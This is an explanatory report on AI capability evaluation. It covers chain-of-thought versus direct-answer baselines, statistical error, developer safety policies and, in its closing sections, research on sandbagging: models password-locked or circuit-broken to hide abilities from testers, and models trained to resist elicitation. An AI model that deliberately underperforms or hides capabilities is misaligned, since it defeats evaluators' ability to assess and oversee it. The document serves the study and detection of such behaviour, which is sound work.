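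AI agents need far larger budgets, because they take many actions and read the results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% chance of success on single cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take a person about 4 hours. AISI treats any score that is still rising at the token limit as a lower bound.

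### Equal attempts and equal compute

The simplest comparison gives the model one attempt at each question with reasoning and one without, but the attempt with reasoning uses much more compute. Zeng and colleagues report that turning on reasoning in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters raised accuracy by 24.1% and used 4.5 times as many tokens. An equal-compute comparison would give the model four or five attempts without reasoning, combined by majority vote or some other rule. If that closed the gap, the extra compute would explain the gain. If a gap remained, it would be evidence that the written steps themselves matter.

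The result depends on how the tester combines the attempts. Suppose that on a question a direct answer takes 50 tokens and is right 30% of the time, while a chain of thought takes 500 tokens and is right 60% of the time. Ten direct answers then use as many tokens as one chain. If a program can check each answer, direct answering does much better, because the probability that at least one of the ten is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If there is no checker and the wrong answers agree with each other, a vote among the ten will usually fail, so the chain of thought does better.

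Testers need to compare methods at both equal attempts and equal compute. Equal attempts matters when a user gets only one try, such as when an action can't be undone. Equal compute is a better test of whether reasoning is worth the extra compute, and of whether a more elaborate method beats plain written reasoning. In both cases, the tester should count the tokens the model used, including those it read, and not rely only on the token limit.

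*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-answering tests and worst on tasks where the model makes lasting changes to its environment, such as to a computer's files. Each new attempt at such a task has to start over.

They also gave six leading models budgets well beyond the usual levels. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A much larger budget added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations.

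These gains reflect both longer work and more guesses, because the model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Comparing such a score with that of a single direct answer would be unfair. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points also comes from only 12 problems, so it represents less than one and a half problems.

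### Sampling error on a 30-question test

Small tests are common in this field, and AIME has only 30 questions. For a model that scores p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is about √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% on 30 questions, this is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or 9 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 32% to 68%. If two such scores have independent errors, their difference has a standard error of √(9.1² + 9.1²) = 12.9 points, so a 10-point gain, which is three more correct answers, can easily be noise.

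Part of this error arises because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The rest arises because these 30 questions may happen to be easier or harder for the model than others of their kind. Write pᵢ for the probability that the model solves question i on one attempt. If it makes K attempts at each question,

variance of the score = [variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K] / n.

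Only the second term contains K, so extra attempts reduce the error from inconsistent answers but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose the model solves ten questions 90% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 10% of the time. With one attempt per question, inconsistent answers contribute 6.9 percentage points of error and the choice of questions contributes 6.0, which combine to 9.1. Ten attempts per question cut the 6.9 to 2.2 and the total to 6.4, but getting the total below 6.0 requires more questions.

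The error from the choice of questions matters only if the tester wants to generalize beyond them, which is usually the goal when estimating capability. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested a statistical method for this on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method separates the sources of variation and estimates how hard each question is.

Running both conditions on the same questions also helps, because a hard set lowers both scores and changes the difference much less. McNemar's test compares the conditions using only the questions on which they disagree. Suppose a model gets 15 of 30 questions right when answering directly and 18 with reasoning. If reasoning corrected three wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 percentage points. If it corrected seven and spoiled four, the standard error is 10.9 points. Neither gain is significant. Even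 in the first case, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. If reasoning spoiled no right answers, it would have to correct six wrong ones, a gain of 20 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Larger benchmarks detect much smaller gains. Guedes de Souza and Panisson compared their models using McNemar's test and found that GPT-OSS's 3.2-point lead over Qwen on GSM8K's 1,319 questions was highly significant.

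Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for repeated runs. NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing. Guedes de Souza and Panisson's results suggest that this variation can be large. At temperature zero, Llama-3 8B got 19.1% of GPQA questions right at one token limit and wrong at a higher one, even counting only responses it had finished. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, but variation between runs seems a likelier cause. A model's input normally doesn't include its token limit, so without such variation, a response that ended within 512 tokens should be identical when the limit is 1,024.

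### Reported gains that shrank on re-testing

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such details change the scores of nine small reasoning models. They ran each model with 20 seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices. The standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on the smallest tests. Changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, changed them by up to 8 points, as did running the same model on different hardware.

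Models trained to follow instructions also did worse when the prompt left out the chat template, the markers placed around each message during their training. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the choice of evaluation software changed scores by only 1–2 points, but in their comparison one model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one package and 17.7% with another.

They then re-tested published models under one set-up, with ten seeds for each AIME exam and decoding settings tuned for each model. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

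| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 28.7 ± 4.8% | 22.3 ± 5.2% |
| The same after reinforcement learning (Open-RS1) | 28.9 ± 6.0% | 21.3 ± 4.2% |
| The same after reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 ± 6.6% | 30.3 ± 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 ± 3.2% | 7.3 ± 3.4% |
| The same after fine-tuning on traces (s1.1) | 19.0 ± 3.2% | 21.0 ± 5.5% |
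| The same after fine-tuning on traces (OpenThinker) | 30.5 ± 6.2% | 26.0 ± 4.4% |

The re-test found no significant improvement for Open-RS1, despite reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests. Of the models other teams built on DeepSeek's 1.5B model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. The gains from fine-tuning on reasoning traces held up much better, including on AIME 2025, the newer exam.

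The ± figures make the comparisons look less certain than they are. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three standard errors, counting only run-to-run noise. Averaging runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of 30 questions, so the second exam is valuable. The poor results for reinforcement learning apply mainly to a model that had already learned from R1's traces. One reinforcement learning method raised the MATH500 score of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematical base model from 64.3% to 79.4%.

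### Keeping test questions out of the tuning

Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test questions makes noise look like a gain. In the example above, the standard deviation between runs on the 30 questions is 6.9 points. If ten equally good prompts are each run once on those questions, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The winning prompt will therefore seem to add more than 10 points, but that advantage will disappear on new questions.

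NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On AIME that would leave only six to nine questions to score, so a tester would do better to tune on earlier exams and keep all of the newest one for the final score. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a similar split at AISI, where testers take worked examples for the prompt from one set, choose techniques on another, and report results on a third. They typically average over five answers per question.

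### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can make few of these checks if a paper does not say whether the model was reasoning. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often papers report this. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The DeepSeek model recorded which settings each paper disclosed, and also read the full text of the 4,766 papers with a machine-readable copy. The researchers checked its labels against a sample they had coded by hand.

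Of 1,044 papers on models capable of reasoning, 23 (2.2%) stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Of 524 full texts, 111 (21.2%) did. The full-text figure is more worrying because abstracts have little room for settings. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A reader told that "AI" failed at a diagnosis often can't find out whether the model was able to reason before answering.

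Gringras and Salahshoor list several limits of their study. They estimate that their search caught about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topics they checked. They had full texts for only a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education over-represented. They used one language model for the extraction, and human coders checked only papers that a model had already selected. They recorded whether a paper described its prompting but did not judge the quality of the prompts. Above all, they did not re-run any evaluation, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with reasoning turned on.

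### What to report

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the most important details would take about two sentences in a typical paper. A comparison between direct answers and written reasoning needs somewhat more:

- the exact model version, the provider and the date of the test
- whether reasoning was on, the effort setting, and the average number of tokens used in each condition
- the token limit, what the software did when a response reached it, and how many responses did
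- the full prompts, temperature and top_p for each condition
- the number of attempts per question, and whether the score is an average, a vote or credit for any success
- how the program extracted answers and matched them to the key
- which questions served for tuning and which for the final score
- the number of questions, the standard error, and how many questions reasoning gained and lost
- scores at several budgets, including one where both conditions use the same total compute

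## How evaluators use the two baselines when they judge risk

A risk assessment estimates what someone could get a model to do, which depends on their access and resources. A person with an ordinary account can rewrite a prompt and turn up the reasoning effort. A thief who has copied the weights can also fine-tune the model, train away its refusals and let it reason for as long as their computing budget allows. Evaluators therefore try to use the elicitation methods available to the people they are worried about. Written reasoning belongs in almost every assessment because almost anyone can prompt a model to produce it.

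### Matching the method to the person

The UK protocol from 2025 lists chain-of-thought reasoning among the prompt techniques to exhaust, and it also links elicitation to different kinds of attacker. AISI notes that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. Subject knowledge helps because an expert can write a better prompt and recognize a wrong answer.

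For the two baselines, this suggests roughly the following minimum.

| Who might misuse the model | What they can change | Least elicitation before a low score means much |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | Prompt, reasoning effort, number of attempts | Written reasoning with an ample token budget, and several prompts |
| A skilled team using the provider's service | Also tools and scaffolds, and sometimes fine-tuning | The same, with a good scaffold, and fine-tuning if the provider sells it |
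| A thief, or anyone if the weights are public | Everything, including the weights | The same, with fine-tuning for the dangerous task and no refusals |
| A later developer building on the model | Everything, with methods not yet invented | The same, plus a safety margin |

The right score also depends on how soon the person using the model can tell whether an attempt worked. Pass@k suits an attacker who sees the result of each attempt on a computer at once, while accuracy on a single attempt suits someone following a long laboratory procedure, who may not find out for weeks.

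### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR published guidelines for measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. METR gives three reasons for not testing the model only in its current form. First, someone may modify the model. Second, even if nobody can modify it, a popular model will have many users trying many approaches, and it is hard to estimate the most that clever prompting might achieve. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with when testers try to raise the score.

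METR's minimum is a scaffold plus basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in a chain of thought, run commands and see the results, and handle tasks that involve more text than it can read at once. METR wrote this before the first public reasoning model appeared, and developers now do most of that fine-tuning themselves.

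Testers then run the model on a development set, find out why it fails, and sort the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The model refuses, or submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix such failures on the development set |
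| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or work on it beforehand and accept what remains |

Testers can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set and treat each failure as the table describes.

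A spurious failure is one that an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct, and the model tends to err in the same direction each time. Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs can be hard to tell apart. Difficulty with mental arithmetic counts as a real failure when the model has no alternative, but as a trade-off when it could have written a program instead. A direct-answer test doesn't let the model write a program, so it can make a weakness look more fundamental than it would be in use.

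A developer who wants a low score has a motive to call every failure real rather than spurious. METR therefore recommends that testers never choose which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score, and that outsiders be able to check the transcripts of failed runs. In its notes on the method, METR also warns that testers will overestimate the model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. Reading all the transcripts also takes a lot of work.

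At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. This can be true even if one of a hundred untried ideas would work, because the declaration rules out only known methods that would predictably produce a large gain. Chain-of-thought prompting is such a method, so testers who have tested only direct answers cannot honestly sign the declaration.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or shown by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

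### How a missed gain changes a verdict

METR's 2024 protocol for a whole evaluation shows how much an elicitation gap can matter to the final judgement. It divides tasks into levels by the time a person needs. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with the limits growing fourfold each time. The tester adds up the model's average success rates on all the levels to get L and converts the total into a horizon in hours:

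H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's illustrations, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above them, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If poor elicitation lowered each of those five success rates by 10 percentage points, L would fall by 0.5 and the horizon would halve to about 51 minutes.

METR judged at the time that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial (over 0.1%) risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. A gap of 10 points, far smaller than many of the gains from written reasoning, would have moved this model from above this threshold to below it. The threshold is no longer useful for judging the strongest models, which AISI has found completing security tasks that take people about four hours.

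The protocol also covers chance errors. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes that threshold, the tester must either run the tasks again or treat the model as above it. More runs narrow the interval, but they don't correct for poor elicitation, which lowers the score on every run.

### What European law requires

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out the most detailed official terms. It applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation to minimize the risk that testers bring out too little of the model's ability, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Suggested methods include adapting test-time compute (inference compute), scaffolding and tools, as well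 as fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and their tests must at least match how the signatories expect customers to use the model. If customers will run it with certain tools, a test without those tools is not enough.

The chapter does not mention chain-of-thought prompting or specify an amount of fine-tuning. A company that tested a reasoning model only on its direct answers would almost certainly fail to meet the requirement, because written reasoning has been standard practice for years. How much fine-tuning is enough is much less clear, because that depends on what counts as the state of the art and how capable the company believes attackers are.

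According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or in another way. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### What the companies have promised

Developers' own policies are less specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies addressed elicitation, while twelve had rules for updating their policies.

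Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the first version, from 2023, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. The current version, in effect since July 2026, prescribes no elicitation method. Instead, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months with its evaluations and reasoning.

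Both approaches have a weakness. A company could spend 1% of its compute on bad prompts and still comply. A promise to match adversaries has a better aim, but outsiders can't judge whether the company kept it unless the company describes what it tried. Companies can also miss basic steps. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, which means sampling several responses and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

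Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", chosen to reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk, so the company's evaluations have to be conservative. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up that research with its models, so there it may also use its own experience as evidence. This is reasonable while the weights stay secret, since outsiders have less access than the staff.

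OpenAI's policy goes furthest in treating test results as lower bounds. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the policy as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do. OpenAI plans to run cheap automated tests often and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. The automated tests suit frequent checks with reasoning turned on, while fine-tuning a special version of each new model takes more time and fits better into a Deep Dive.

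### What developers report doing

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers reported eliciting capabilities from their leading models. Anthropic reported using extended thinking when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and gave results for five attempts on long virology questions. It also tested "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per challenge in GPT-5's cybersecurity tests. It used helpful-only versions and other custom training "where relevant", but did not specify which evaluations these were. Google DeepMind reported using a scaffold with chain-of-thought and reflection loops for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 10 to 50 attempts per security task.

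The comparison found no mention of elicitation from the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). They may have done some without reporting it, but readers have no reason to treat their models' low scores as limits on what the models can do.

Fine-tuning a helpful-only version of a model stops refusals from counting as failures, whereas fine-tuning on reasoning traces is meant to improve the answers. For a model that already reasons well, removing refusals may be more useful, especially on dangerous subjects where refusals are common. NAAIMES asks testers to record whether safeguards were on and any attempts to get around them.

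A low score matters most when a company uses it to justify going without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so OpenAI applied safeguards in both areas. Better elicitation in those areas could change the decision only if it showed a still higher level of capability. OpenAI also concluded that none of the three models reached High in AI self-improvement, and weak elicitation could most easily undermine that conclusion.

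A company can also act before it has a firm estimate, since a few strong results are enough for a warning. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### A worst-case test of an open model

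Evaluators should fine-tune a model more thoroughly in their tests if its weights will be published, because anyone can retrain it after release and the developer cannot withdraw it. Before OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models in 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS to be as capable as possible in two fields, biology and cybersecurity. They then compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights are secret. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields, so this comparison tested whether the worst case would reach a dangerous level. They also compared the fine-tuned model with open models from other developers to test whether the release would give attackers much that they did not already have.

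The fine-tuned model did worse than o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the frontier substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a much better basis for a decision than the released model's score, because the testers did what they feared an attacker would do. It still gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since attackers have years to find better training methods. The conclusion also relies on o3's rating, which came from an evaluation with its own elicitation gap. The comparison with other open models is more robust, provided that attackers could improve those models by about as much.

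### What outside evaluators can and cannot do

Outside evaluators can check a developer's work, but they often cannot apply both baselines. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what different kinds of access make possible. Most evaluators get "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought.

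An evaluator who cannot see the model's reasoning can still benefit from it, because the model still reasons before it answers. When an answer is wrong, the reasoning might show whether the model decided not to help, misread the question, or understood the problem and made one slip at the end. Without seeing the reasoning, the evaluator cannot tell these failures apart or sort them as METR recommends. The model may also be underperforming deliberately, and the reasoning is one of the few places where that might show.

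An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model cannot measure what someone who stole its weights could get it to do. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify, either because the weights are public or because the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. A helpful-only version of the model is a partial substitute because it does not refuse requests, but it gives the evaluator no control over training.

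Some providers let evaluators see the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, which can greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a model gives the right direct answer with probability 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 1,000 attempts to see it once, but could read that probability directly. The saving is smaller when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each response shows the answer's probability after only one of many possible chains of reasoning.

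Evaluators also often have little time. The EU chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests with reasoning turned on, but can seldom build a new scaffold, train a special version of the model or repeat a test that went wrong.

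Companies have reasons to limit access, since evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets and a dangerous fine-tuned version would be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can largely manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators fine-tune through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The EU chapter already calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access, including, as appropriate, to chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It also requires outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or when the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

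A result from an outside evaluator is most useful when it comes with a list of what the evaluator could not try. If the evaluator could not fine-tune the model, a low score is evidence about what ordinary users can get it to do, but only weak evidence about what someone who stole the weights could do by fine-tuning them.

### Safety margins

Someone may later get better results from a model than its testers did, so many policies leave a gap between the measured score and the level that would trigger action. The EU chapter requires this safety margin to account for possible under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and adjusts them if progress speeds up.

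The margin is hard to size. Anthropic's original buffer was a factor of six in scale. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to a test score, a sixfold increase, or about 2.6 doublings, adds 13 points. Leaving out a method that adds 15 points would then use up the whole buffer before the model was scaled up at all. On school mathematics problems in 2022, chain-of-thought prompting alone raised scores more than a sixfold increase would have. A margin therefore cannot replace the baselines and can only cover what is left after testers have applied them.

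Anthropic found that it could not use its techniques to make confident predictions about the buffer, and one set of its evaluations was not designed to establish the sixfold figure. It relied on rough predictions instead. Past experiments offer some guidance on the buffer's size. For example, METR added 8 points to GPT-4's score after OpenAI's own post-training, but that gain was uncertain and came from one old model.

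METR suggests checking margins afterwards, either by having a second team try to raise the score or by having the developer wait and compare its projection with what the model turns out to do. Few other methods could show whether margins have been wide enough, and evaluators could use a record of such checks in the next assessment instead of guessing.

### A worked assessment

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a new reasoning model and a test of 200 problems in a hazardous field of science. The developer's policy calls for stronger protection if the people the developer worries about could use the model to get 70% of the problems right. Users would find it hard to recognize a wrong answer, so the developer measures accuracy on a single attempt. It chooses the prompt, settings and training using only a separate development set.

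| Condition | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 44 | 22% |
| Reasoning on, limit of 8,000 tokens | 78 | 39% |
| Reasoning on, limit of 64,000 tokens | 90 | 45% |
| The same, helpful-only version | 98 | 49% |
| The same, with spurious failures fixed | 104 | 52% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 114 | 57% |

Turning reasoning on adds 17 points. Many responses hit the first token limit, so the developer raises it until the score stops rising. The helpful-only version answers some questions that the ordinary model refused. The developer then reads the transcripts and finds six correct answers that the grading program could not parse. Fine-tuning adds another 5 points, and it does not matter here whether the training revealed an ability or added one, because a thief could fine-tune the model too.

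The developer now estimates that an ordinary user who finds a way around the refusals could reach about 52%, and a thief about 57%. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points for both, so the 95% intervals are 45–59% and 50–64%. The developer adds 8 points to allow for better elicitation in future, which raises the intervals to 53–67% for the user and 58–72% for the thief.

The user's range lies below 70%, so the developer can argue for offering the model through its own service without the stronger protection. The thief's range includes 70%, so the developer should guard the weights as if the model had crossed the threshold and not publish them. If the developer had tested only direct answers, the same calculation would have given an upper limit of about 36%, and even publishing the weights would have seemed safe.

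The first conclusion is fragile because a margin of 16 points, which is also consistent with the evidence from GPT-4, would change the user's range to 61–75%, which includes the threshold. More test problems would narrow the range but would not show which margin is right. Before relying on the smaller margin, the developer could give a second team a few weeks to try to score above 52% without changing the model's weights.

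## When a model still scores too low after both methods

A model may still score below its capability after testers have let it reason at length and fine-tuned it on good examples. To test how well elicitation works, researchers train a model to hide an ability they have already measured unless it is given a key. They then try to recover the ability as a tester would, without the key.

### Locking an ability behind a password

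Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned capable models on two kinds of example. When a password appeared before and after a problem, the model learned to give a strong answer. Without the password, it learned to imitate a much weaker model. If x is a problem, the training set is

{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}.

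The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a different sentence in the password's place, so the model learned to respond only to the password. After training, the model scores poorly by default. Its score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters and covered four tasks: writing programs, solving competition problems from MATH, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the first three, they imitated Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers used separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test.

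### How few demonstrations it takes

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and mathematics, so on MATH the model was trained on one example of worked reasoning. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from a multiple-choice answer and can memorize it more easily. Choosing one of four letters conveys at most two bits of information, while a written solution gives the model hundreds of tokens of the desired behaviour.

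Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. On MATH, training on one subject area or one difficulty level worked about as well as training on all of them. Training also transferred between programming and mathematics in a model with both abilities locked, and between subjects that each had their own password. On MMLU, the amount of transfer depended on the subject.

Poor demonstrations limited how well the locked model scored, no matter how many there were. When Llama 7B wrote the demonstrations, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

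Explaining mistakes in programs posed a similar problem. Fine-tuning on the reference explanations left a large gap, but fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations closed it. Further training had made the strong model better than a model that only imitates the references, so the references were probably a poor guide to what the locked model could do.

### Rewards instead of demonstrations

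Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for cases where a tester has no good demonstrations but can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In one form, expert iteration, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 solutions and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well on MATH. Pythia-1B is very bad at competition problems, so a model that imitated it produced few correct solutions to reward. Reinforcement learning did not recover the ability at all in models locked to produce random tokens. Ordinary reasoning training also stalls on very hard problems because the model makes too few correct attempts. A short round of fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then produced some correct solutions that reinforcement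 learning could reward.

Researchers also showed in 2026 that models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their abilities. A score that stays flat during reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Locks that resist fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared elicitation methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a version that adds circuit-breaking to make unlocking harder. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal states, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state failed.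 *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then ran their own tests on school science questions and reported the share of the gap that each method recovered:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. After circuit-breaking, it recovered at most 19% on the one model tested. The ability was still there, since the model did nearly as well with the password as it had before circuit-breaking, and removing the circuit-breaking component restored the ordinary password lock.

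*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result for the models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives accuracy for versions built on a Mistral base model and on one trained to follow instructions. The ± figures show the spread over five training runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
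|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five answered questions in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 ± 11.9% | 21.5 ± 11.0% | 55.2 ± 5.2% | 34.0 ± 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 ± 17.1% | 17.8 ± 4.2% | 58.4 ± 2.3% | 29.4 ± 10.7% |

Both kinds of prompting beat fine-tuning on the models with ordinary locks, but fine-tuning did about as well as the best prompt on one of the circuit-broken models. The table doesn't include scores with the password, so the share of performance each method recovered is unknown.

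The training data may explain much of the disagreement. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU's general academic questions, while the locks in *The Elicitation Game* concern hazardous knowledge. But ordinary fine-tuning also made poor use of these demonstrations, which were informative enough to unlock the models. A method that used the same number of them to train small adjustments to selected parts of the network reached about 52% on both password-locked models.

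A tester can run both methods and keep the higher score. Prompting takes little effort, and in two of these four cases a tester who used only fine-tuning would have missed a large part of the model's ability.

The scoring method also affects the estimate. Le and colleagues tried to unlock a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* by editing its internal state. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers lowered the recovery to 35%.

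### Training on the tested task and on other tasks

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested fine-tuning on larger models. Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams, and one built models for the other to investigate. Two of these were 70-billion-parameter Llama models that imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama unless they received a password. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, did so only on security puzzles that required tools.

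Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task, repeated over many passes, removed the underperformance in both models. Cedar always scored higher after training than it did with the password. Oak gained about 35 points on the security puzzles from training but only 13 from the password, so training did more than unlock what the researchers had hidden. Some of the extra gain may be luck, because the method keeps whichever stage of training scores highest on the evaluation itself.

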